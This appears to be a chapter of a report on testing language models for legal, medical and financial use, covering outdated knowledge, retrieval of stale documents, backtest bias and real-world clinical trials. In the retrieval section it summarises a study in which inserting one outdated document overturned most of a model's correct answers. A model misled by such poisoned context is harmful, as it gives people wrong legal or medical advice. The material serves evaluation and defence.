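| 2023–2024 | 20 | 7 | 11 | 2 | 35% |
| 2025 to mid-2026 | 20 | 1 | 17 | 2 | 5% |

The share falls years before the stated cutoff. If the cutoff were a sharp boundary, the share would stay near 95% through 2024 and then drop sharply. For rules that changed between 2021 and 2024, the model failed to give the current answer 21 times, and in 18 of those it gave the old rule. Such answers are hard for staff to catch because they were once correct. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model can support outdated cancer treatment advice with evidence that was valid under earlier standards.

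Given these results, the office should not rely on the model's memory for any rule that changed after 2020. The exact year is uncertain, because 12 correct answers out of 20 are consistent with a true rate of about 39% to 78%. The office should also test the model on rules its clients ask about, since famous reforms would probably make the model look more up to date than it is.

### Revised medical guidance

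The decline is similarly gradual with real guidelines. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between old and new versions of clinical guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know." GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose the current one 55% of the time and the outdated one 25% of the time.

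Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' stated cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text. Their questions named the year of the guideline, which doctors seldom do, so the models might have done worse on a test without dates.

In the same study, Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question so that the old recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy was only about a quarter to a half of what it had been for current guidance, which is evidence that the models do not simply default to old recommendations. The researchers also asked GPT-5 whether it agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. It switched from one to the other at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases. A hospital that uses a model to review whether a patient's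 treatment in 2018 followed the guidance of the time should therefore test it on old guidance too.

Vladika and colleagues report that eight models gave outdated answers to 32% to 41% of 512 medical questions on which Cochrane had changed its conclusion. The models chose between "supported," "refuted" and "not enough information," so random guessing alone would have produced the outdated answer a third of the time. Their larger set of 16,501 questions gives better evidence of outdated knowledge. The average score of five models on that set was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the newer questions may also have been harder.

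The problem may be smaller in newer models. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested 12 models on medical recommendations that had been reversed. All 12 scored at or near 100% on reversals from long before their training. On recent reversals, accuracy was 61% for a small Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test that also covered law, software and the policies of online platforms, GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly, depending on the field.

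### Changes in the law

There is less evidence from law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and the search service Perplexity on 60 cases in Indian contract law. Ten of the cases concerned specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Indian courts used to grant it at their discretion, but a 2018 amendment made it the normal remedy, with exceptions.

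On the 20 cases about how contracts are formed, the systems were right 80% to 100% of the time. On the 10 cases about specific performance, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The amendment was already years old when the systems were tested, so their training cutoffs can't explain the errors. John and colleagues suggest that the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the new statute in the training text, but they had no access to that text and offer this only as a hypothesis.

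With ten cases, one answer changes a score by ten percentage points. Part of the law was also unsettled. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024. A lawyer should check that each rule in a staleness test has a single current answer.

The systems' stated confidence was little help in spotting their errors. In 19 of the 60 cases, Meta AI gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. The prompt told the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

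### What retrieval repairs

Retrieval can correct a model's outdated knowledge if it finds the right document. When Ahmed and colleagues gave four open models a document with the current rule, the models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. The obvious first fix for the legal-aid office is therefore to add the current statute to the model's input.

Complicated revisions are harder. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations and gave 14 models the old recommendation along with text from the new guideline. They then checked whether each response reflected the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every part of the revision:

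| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the full revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Most of the incomplete answers left something out, such as a restriction on which patients should receive a treatment, rather than repeating the old rule. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its responses. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3% but had no clear effect on completeness.

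GPT-5 extracted the revisions and graded the answers, so the figures depend partly on how well it did both. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses and found an even larger gap: 92% reflected the change, but only 52% included all of it. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete responses clinically incorrect. A hospital should therefore check the conditions and exceptions in an answer as well as its main recommendation.

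Lawyers face a similar problem with court decisions. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether five models could identify the decisions overruled by a US Supreme Court opinion when given its full text. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a complete and correct answer for 73% of 236 items. GPT-5 was right on 82% of items from 1954 onward but only 35% of those from before 1882, a group of just 17. The test measures reading rather than memory, and it suggests that a legal database should label overruled cases instead of leaving the model to work out their status from the opinions.

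### Old documents in the index

Retrieval can also make a correct answer wrong. A search index often holds several versions of a guideline or statute, and old versions can match a question as well as new ones. *HoH* (2025) found that retrieval models returned outdated passages for more than half of its test questions, and that outdated passages harmed answers far more than irrelevant ones did.

Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly without any documents and added one genuine but outdated document, labelled with its year. This turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Many retrieval systems include a similar instruction to stop models from inventing answers, so an organization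 should test its own wording with old documents. Better memory may not protect a model. In a stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

Putting a date on each passage helps less than stating when its rule stopped applying. For 50 reversed rules, Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document and changed only the question's stated date. The models' answers changed little, whether that date fell before or after the reversal. When the researchers added a statement of when the old rule had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly between the old and new answers for all 50 rules, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

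The reason may be that a publication date doesn't show whether a rule is still in force. A statute from 1990 may still be current, and a guideline from last year may already have been replaced. The legal-aid office could add three fields to every document in its index: the date the rule took effect, the date it ended, and the document that replaced it. It should keep old versions, because a tenant's dispute may fall under the rule that applied when the landlord gave notice.

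Software can also rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with one current and two outdated documents per question, and it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

Giving a model more ways to search may not solve the problem either. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to two sets of medical search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 points, and the other lowered it by 3.2. In one failure they examined, the system found the right guideline but also collected web pages that conflicted with it.

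The office can extend its staleness test to cover retrieval by asking each question four times: with no document, with the current one, with the old one, and with both. Comparing the results shows how much the current document helps, how much the old one hurts, and whether the model can pick the current one when given both.

### Look-ahead bias in financial tests

In finance, a model's knowledge of later events can be the problem. Investors often backtest a trading strategy, which means simulating it on past prices. If a language model makes the trades, its training data may cover what happened next. A model with a 2024 training cutoff that "predicts" share prices for 2021 can draw on years of articles about which companies did well. This look-ahead bias makes the strategy look better in the backtest than it would perform in real use.

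Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, compared simulated trading before and after models' cutoffs. The models traded five large American technology stocks from April to September 2021, and again from July to December 2024. Simply holding the stocks returned about 25% in both periods. The table gives each strategy's return minus that of holding the stocks, in percentage points:

| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
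|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, with a 2020 cutoff | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The three standard models beat the market easily in 2021 and lost most or all of their advantage in 2024. Pitinf-Large, a commercial model whose makers say it knows nothing after January 2020, had no such drop. This pattern fits look-ahead bias, but the evidence is weak. Random trades, which don't depend on memory, also lost 10.3 points relative to the market. The test covered only five stocks and two half-year periods, so luck could have affected the results considerably. Benhenda partly acknowledges this, calling the work a proof of concept and asking for more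 stocks and periods.

Work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, which Benhenda cites, gives more direct evidence that models remember prices. GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with less than 1% error for dates within its training period. Its errors grew sharply for later dates.

Researchers have tried to remove the bias in two ways. *DatedGPT* trains a separate model from scratch for each year, each on about 100 billion tokens of text available up to then. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, instead adjust an existing model's output to reduce the influence of remembered outcomes. They ranked eleven models by their returns before and after the cutoff, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 without the adjustment and 0.85 with it. Even an uncorrected backtest may therefore help an investor choose between models,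 though it can greatly overstate what the chosen model will earn.

The simplest protection is to test only on events after the date of the latest text the model could have been trained on. The effective cutoff is unsuitable because it can be earlier than that date. RedPajama fitted Wikipedia from 2019 best, but its training data also included pages from 2023, so a backtest on 2021 would be contaminated. For a model with public weights, the release date is a firm upper limit, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out, but it is less reliable for a model available only through a provider's service. Testing after the release date leaves little data for a new model. With monthly trades, a model released six months ago can be tested on only six rounds of decisions, too few to tell skill from luck.

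## Testing on real cases and with real users

The legal-aid office now knows which subjects its model covers thinly and which rules it may have learned in an outdated version. To find out how often its advice would be wrong, the office has to test the model on cases like those the office will receive. Medical researchers seldom do this. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 5% of studies used real patient data.

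### Building a test from the intended use

The office could start by drawing 400 questions at random from last year's files. It should keep each question as the tenant or caseworker first worded it, because tidying a question means deciding which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes this point about medical benchmarks, which start from cases that someone has already organized. Such benchmarks can't show whether a model would have asked about a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

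Some test cases should be more recent than all of the model's training data, and some should come from another site. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that splitting one office's files at random into training and test sets is not enough, because both sets will have the same quirks. If a caseworker writes "priority" on files she expects to win, a model fine-tuned on half of the office's files could learn to rely on that word. It would then do well on the other half but badly at an office where nobody writes "priority".

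Developers can also hold out whole types of case. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* excluded certain diseases from the training notes and tested on them separately. The study also used notes from a second health system. The underlying models' pretraining data probably covered the held-out diseases, so testing on them shows whether skills learned in fine-tuning carry over to other diseases, not how a model handles a disease absent from all its training data.

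The correct answers for test cases need to come from a source other than the model, and existing records may not provide them. Normand and colleagues checked how often patients' medication changed in the three months after a doctor or pharmacist reviewed it. It changed for 30.8% of patients when the reviewer recorded a problem and for 30.2% when the reviewer recorded none. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell from the records who had a problem, and asked a clinician to judge each case.

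At the legal-aid office, two lawyers could answer each question separately before seeing the model's answer, and a third could settle disagreements. The rate at which the first two agree also gives the office a standard of comparison for the model. If they agree on only 85% of questions, the office can't reasonably expect a model to agree with either of them on 99%.

The office should run each question several times, since a model can give different answers to the same input. When Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times per patient and scored each run from 0 to 1, the average gap between a patient's best and worst scores was 0.55.

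Finally, the office should report the results and the number of cases for each kind of question. A model that makes no errors on 20 questions about the city rent board could still have a true error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the office would need about 300 questions without an error.

### Reweighting an existing test

An organization that can't collect a new test set can sometimes correct an old one. The developer in the first section's worked example had tested its adviser on 900 routine and 100 complex cases, but half of the clinic's cases are complex. The clinic can give each test case an importance weight, which is the ratio of its kind's share in use to its share in the test:

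w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

Routine cases get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and complex cases get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The adviser made 45 errors on routine cases and 40 on complex ones, so the weighted total is 45 × 0.556 + 40 × 5 = 225 errors per thousand cases. This gives the correct accuracy for the clinic, 77.5%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because each complex case now counts nine times as much as a routine one. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information is

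n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

The rule uses only the weights, but in this example the heavily weighted complex cases also have less predictable results, so the true figure is nearer 280. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 cases drawn from the clinic. Adding 400 complex cases to the test would reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points, so the clinic should add those rather than more routine cases.

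Reweighting works only if the adviser is as accurate on the clinic's complex cases as on the developer's. It can't correct for a kind of case missing from the test, because the formula would then divide by zero. It also requires someone to record the feature that matters, which nobody did in the earlier troponin example.

### Testing simulated patient timelines

Some medical models return forecasts instead of advice. Developers train them on health records to generate possible futures for a patient, each a dated series of diagnoses, procedures and test results. To estimate the risk of readmission, a hospital might generate 100 futures for a patient. If 60 include a readmission, the reported risk is 60%. But this is a frequency among simulated futures, and real patients may do better or worse.

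Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) proposes five criteria for evaluating these models:

- **Frequency:** report performance on rare and common events separately.
- **Calibration:** compare predicted risks with what happens to real patients.
- **Completion:** report how often the model fails to generate a full timeline.
- **Shortcuts:** check whether forecasts depend on administrative entries, such as discharge codes, instead of the patient's condition.
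- **Other populations:** test the model on fundamentally different patients without retraining it.

Rare events show why the first criterion matters. If an event has a 1% chance in each simulated future, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in any of 100 futures, and the hospital would then report a risk of zero. The hospital's estimates will also be too low if timelines for the sickest patients break off most often and it discards the incomplete ones.

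In Stanford HAI's *Measuring What Medical AI Can Actually Do* (October 2026), Nigam Shah, who contributed to these criteria, and Jonathan Chen look back on three years of building harder, more realistic medical benchmarks.

### Medication reviews on NHS records

Normand and colleagues tested whether a language model could review patients' medication, using records that cover 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. Their main system used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. For each patient, it had to decide whether there was a problem that required action, list the problems, and propose what to do. A clinician with expertise in medication safety marked its output for 277 patients:

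| Measure | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a problem, and the system flagged one | 206 of 206 (100%) |
| Had no problem, and the system flagged none | 59 of 71 (83.1%) |
| Had a problem, and the system identified all of them correctly | 121 of 206 (58.7%) |
| As above, and the proposed action was also correct | 71 of 121 (58.7%) |
| Fully correct output, including patients with no problem | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

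The 46.9% includes the 59 patients for whom the system correctly proposed no intervention. Among the 206 who needed one, its output was fully correct for only 71, or 34%. A medical practice that saw only the 100% sensitivity would expect the system to perform far better than it did.

The researchers sorted 178 failures into five types:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Advising a patient to stop methotrexate because of an interaction, without consulting the specialist, although stopping could cause a serious relapse |
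| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart medicine for a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months before |
| Misunderstanding how care works in the UK | 30 | Treating 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril as a duplicate, when the patient needed both to make up 3.75 mg |
| Factual error | 25 | Describing Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, as an opioid |
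| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before discussing an alternative |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so retrieving drug information would not fix most of them. Normand and colleagues suggest that local prescribing conventions rarely appear in the sources available for training. This can't fully explain the ramipril error, because they told the system in the prompt that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

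The test itself may have caused some failures. The prompt required specific, decisive actions and allowed referral to a specialist only if the system also stated what needed to happen. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged overconfidence. The system also received only coded entries, without doctors' free-text notes, and could not ask for more information. A doctor's note about a frail patient's wishes might have prevented the advice to restart her heart medicines.

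The study probably also made the system look better than it was because the clinician saw the system's output while judging each patient, which can pull a judge toward agreement. The researchers used the repeated runs to estimate this effect. The system flagged a previously flagged patient again 96.4% of the time, but left a previously unflagged patient unflagged only 62.9% of the time. At those rates, a fresh run would have matched the clinician's yes-or-no verdict for about 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician had seen.

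About 4% of the patients in the pool met at least one standard warning sign of unsafe prescribing, but the researchers drew a third of their sample from this group. The 46.9% therefore doesn't estimate how often the system would be right across the region. It might do better there, because it scored higher on patients with fewer medicines (an average of 0.83 for those with up to four, and 0.65 for those with 15 or more). But it might also raise more false alarms, because more patients would have nothing wrong.

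A clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm and 43.5% mild harm if someone followed the advice without checking it. One failure, an instruction to stop a heart drug at once, could have caused severe harm.

The team couldn't test the largest models because of computing limits in the secure research environment. On an automated measure, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.46 and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.33. Larger models may do better still, but the study doesn't show by how much. No doctors completed the same task, so the 46.9% can't be compared with what a doctor would achieve from the same coded records.

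### When members of the public ask the questions

In the NHS study, the software supplied the patient's record, but a person who consults a chatbot has to decide what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the effect of this in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a young man with a sudden severe headache. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of them, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Cohere's Command R+. Participants in a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

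The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but much of that performance disappeared in conversation:

| Stage | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model, at some point in the conversation | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Participants with a model chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and the models alone did so in only 56.3%.

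Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Across the whole trial, the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were barely able to pick out the better suggestions. Small changes in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

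Ordinary tests did not predict these results. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, weren't much better predictors. They did better than the real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the people's. The legal-aid office therefore can't rely on simulated tenants to show how real tenants would fare. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares testing with real users to the clinical trials required for new drugs.

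The participants were healthy people working from a script. Someone with real symptoms might describe them better, or worse if frightened. Participants also listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one, which may explain part of the drop from 94.9%. But short lists can't explain why the control group did better.

The trial's models date from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions. Two papers from August 2026 are relevant. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. That study used written cases, so the product's errors can't be blamed on patients who left out information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes tests of whether newer models ask key questions first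 and correct a patient's unsafe plan, but it calls these tests a structured demonstration. Neither paper repeats the trial or shows whether people now make better decisions with a model than without one.

### Emergency cases in Boston

Language models also performed poorly in early tests on hospital records. *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine* reports that models lagged behind medical experts when Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested them on realistic clinical decisions in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. Mukundan and colleagues write that the models gathered information poorly, made poor diagnostic and treatment decisions, and lacked robustness. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are more than two years old.

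The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They took 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and gave OpenAI's o1 the text of each patient's record as it stood at three points. Two experienced doctors worked from the same information. Each produced a list of likely diagnoses, and two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The blinding worked, since both scorers answered "can't tell" for more than 80% of the lists. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

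| Point in the patient's visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two points. By the time of admission, o1 was ahead of the better doctor by only two patients. The scorers agreed on the score for just 54% of the lists, which adds some noise but shouldn't favor the model if the scorers couldn't recognize its work.

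Brodeur and colleagues also ran five experiments with written cases, using an earlier version, o1-preview. On five cases about how to manage a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. It included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 published diagnostic puzzles. Its accuracy was 79.8% on puzzles from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.59), so it is not clear evidence that o1-preview had memorized the answers, though a comparison of this size could miss a moderate effect. On 20 teaching cases, 78 of its 80 responses earned a perfect score for written reasoning, compared with 28 of 80 from experienced doctors. But it was not significantly better than those doctors at listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss, and its lead over doctors on six older diagnostic cases was not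 significant either.

The study's December 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The journal version dropped the word "superhuman." Brodeur and three of his co-authors have since led a wider report on clinical AI. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) introduces that report with a warning that many claims of superhuman performance rest on narrow or controlled evaluations.

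The emergency cases are harder to dismiss on those grounds. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department." He later told Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), that this doesn't mean deploying the model would improve patient care. The study covers only one hospital and only text. Emergency doctors also often have to decide how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them before they know the diagnosis.

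### Why the results differ

The three main studies measured different things:

| | Boston emergency cases | NHS medication reviews | Oxford trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | o1 | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| Source of the facts | Text in the hospital record | Coded record entries | A member of the public |
| Task | List likely diagnoses | Find every problem and propose the right action | Name a relevant condition and choose what to do |
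| Compared with | Two doctors | No one | People using their usual sources |

In Boston, nurses and doctors had examined the patient and written down what they considered important before the model received anything, whereas in the Oxford trial nobody with medical training had selected the facts the model received. Rodman told Narang that language models are good at combining information a doctor has collected, but poor at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient and calling people who know them.

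The tasks also differed in difficulty. In the Boston study, a list of diagnoses could count as a success if one entry was very close, but the NHS system had to find every problem and then choose the right action. If Normand and colleagues had only measured whether the system noticed a problem, they would also have reported a near-perfect result. Model age is a poor explanation for the contrast between the studies, because gpt-oss-120b is newer than o1.

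The choice of comparison can make the same performance look good or bad. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports a study of 21 models on 29 written cases. All the models failed more than 80% of the time at listing possible diagnoses early in a case, but less than 40% of the time at naming the final diagnosis. In the Boston study, o1 was also least accurate early, when patients arrived, but its lead over the doctors was largest then because they found that stage even harder. The two studies may also have marked lists of diagnoses by different standards.

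A model can do well alone without much helping the person who uses it. In an earlier experiment that Brodeur and colleagues use for comparison, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on six diagnostic cases, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The problem in the Oxford trial therefore also occurs among people with medical training.

A well-designed system can still help. Normand and colleagues summarize a trial of a GPT-4o-based system across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. Patients' own reports of how they fared differed only slightly between the two groups, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4o was also one of the models that failed to help people in the Oxford trial, but in Nairobi the system was part of the electronic health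 record and acted as a safety net for trained staff.

Mukundan and colleagues argue that such a trial is evidence for the combination of model, staff and workflow that the researchers tested, but not for the model on its own. An organization can run a small version of the comparison itself. The legal-aid office could have caseworkers answer half of the test questions with the model and half without, assigned at random, and also record the answers the model gives on its own. If the model alone scores 90% and caseworkers score 70% with or without it, the office should change how it presents the model's advice before looking for a better model.

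### What a test score implies about future use

Mukundan and colleagues argue that, for open-ended use, a model's test accuracy doesn't establish its chance of being right unless the office can justify assumptions about future questions. By their argument, if the model answers 95% of test questions correctly, the office can't tell tenants on that basis alone that the model has a 95% chance of being right.

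The reason is that overall accuracy depends on two things: accuracy on each kind of question, and the share of each kind in use. A test can estimate accuracy only on the kinds it includes. If a share u of future questions is of kinds the office never tested, and the model's accuracy on the rest is a, then its overall accuracy lies somewhere between

(1 − u)a and (1 − u)a + u,

depending on whether it gets all or none of the untested questions wrong. With a = 95% and u = 20%, the range is 76% to 96%. If the office has no idea of u, the lower limit is zero. More test questions of the same kinds would make the estimate of a more precise but tell the office nothing about u.

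What people type in a conversation depends partly on the model's replies, which makes testing harder. Users will usually give the date of an eviction notice if the model asks for it, but not if the model guesses. If the office tests a new model on transcripts from an old one, the test will contain answers to questions the new model might never have asked. The office also can't tell for certain from past conversations what users will type after the interface changes.

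This arguably applies to all evidence. Doctors act on the results of drug trials, which also depend on the assumption that future patients will resemble those in the trial. Mukundan and colleagues accept that tests of specific scenarios can support narrower claims. The assumption is harder to justify for a general chatbot, because anyone can type anything into it, whereas doctors can specify who should take a drug and at what dose. But as with a drug trial, the office needs only a reasonable case for its assumptions, not proof.

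A bounded workflow makes that case easier. The office could offer a form instead of an open chat window. The form would take only questions about eviction notices and require the type of tenancy, the county and the date of the notice. Software would send anything else to a caseworker. The office could then draw its test from submitted forms and estimate how common each kind of question is. If only 2% of forms contain something it hasn't tested, the range narrows to between 93% and 95%, before allowing for sampling error.

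Even then, the estimate applies only while the test conditions hold. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit limits on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers. If the office added a Spanish form or the provider replaced the model, the office would need to test again before repeating its claim.

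## Testing with missing, noisy and contradictory information

Some questions in the legal-aid office's files are incomplete or garbled, but there are probably too few of each kind to show which defects cause errors. The office can create more examples by running a degradation test, in which it takes cases with known answers, removes or alters part of the information, and measures how the model's advice changes.

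Published cases, like medical benchmarks, have fewer gaps than the information people receive in practice because someone has already organized them. On a ward, findings arrive over several hours from different people, and some never reach the record. A command post also receives information in fragments, some late and some contradictory.

Users also introduce errors. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typing errors. Patients may leave out details they consider private, and dictated notes can contain a word that sounds like the intended one.

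### How to run a degradation test

The office could proceed as follows:

1. Choose complete cases with known answers, and list the facts in each, such as the county, the type of tenancy and the date of the notice.
2. Run each complete case several times, to see how often the advice changes when the text doesn't.
3. Remove one fact at a time, to find out which ones the advice depends on.
4. Raise the dose by removing two facts, then three. In separate versions, add typing errors or conflicting statements.
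5. Have a lawyer read each altered case and write down the best response to it.
6. Record whether the model's advice is right, how confident it claims to be, and whether it asks for the missing fact.

The fifth step matters because removing a fact can change the best response. Suppose tenants have ten days to answer an eviction claim that arrived by post, but only five if someone handed it to them. If 60% of claims arrive by post and a question doesn't mention the method of delivery, even the best guess, ten days, will be right only 60% of the time, so the model should ask how the claim was delivered. If the office marked only whether the deadline was right, a model that guessed would outscore one that asked.

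The table shows invented results for 100 questions. An answer counts as right if it matches the advice for the complete case.

| Facts removed | Right advice | Wrong advice | Asked for a missing fact | Accuracy when it gave advice | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 6 | 2 | 94% | 93% |
| 1 | 74 | 20 | 6 | 79% | 91% |
| 2 | 50 | 41 | 9 | 55% | 90% |
| 3 | 31 | 58 | 11 | 35% | 88% |

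Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when information is missing. The more serious problem is that a caseworker would get almost no warning of it, because the model seldom requests the missing information and its confidence falls by only 5 percentage points while its accuracy falls by 59.

### Military plans made from partial reports

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to military planning. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, replaced the names of countries and places with generic ones, and asked nine models what to do. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro to Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on a laptop.

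In one scenario, government troops must reopen a supply route during a dust storm. Rebels hold a six-story building beside a crowded maternity hospital, and the troops are short of ammunition. Each plan could earn up to three points for its choice of targets, three for its use of forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own side. Dividing the total by ten gives a score from 0 to 1.

The models made mistakes even with complete information. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan for this scenario ruled out shelling the building to protect the hospital, but had snipers shoot at fuel cans in the courtyard between the building and the hospital. Scores also depended on the type of conflict. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.93 on wars between states and 0.75 on "hybrid" conflicts, which fall between war and peace. Li and colleagues suggest that training text describes wars between states more fully, but did not measure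 this.

They then deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, with the same deletions for every model. Opus 4.6, the best of the nine, scored as follows:

| Information missing | Score | Fall from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | – |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Li and colleagues show the 80% results only on a graph. Each fall is larger than the one before, so an evaluator who stopped at 20% would have concluded that missing information hardly matters.

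Another test replaced the same shares of the tactical information with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40% replaced, Opus 4.6 scored 0.48, worse than its score with 60% missing. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Contradictions may do more damage than deletions because a conflicting report may be false, while the facts left after a deletion are still true.

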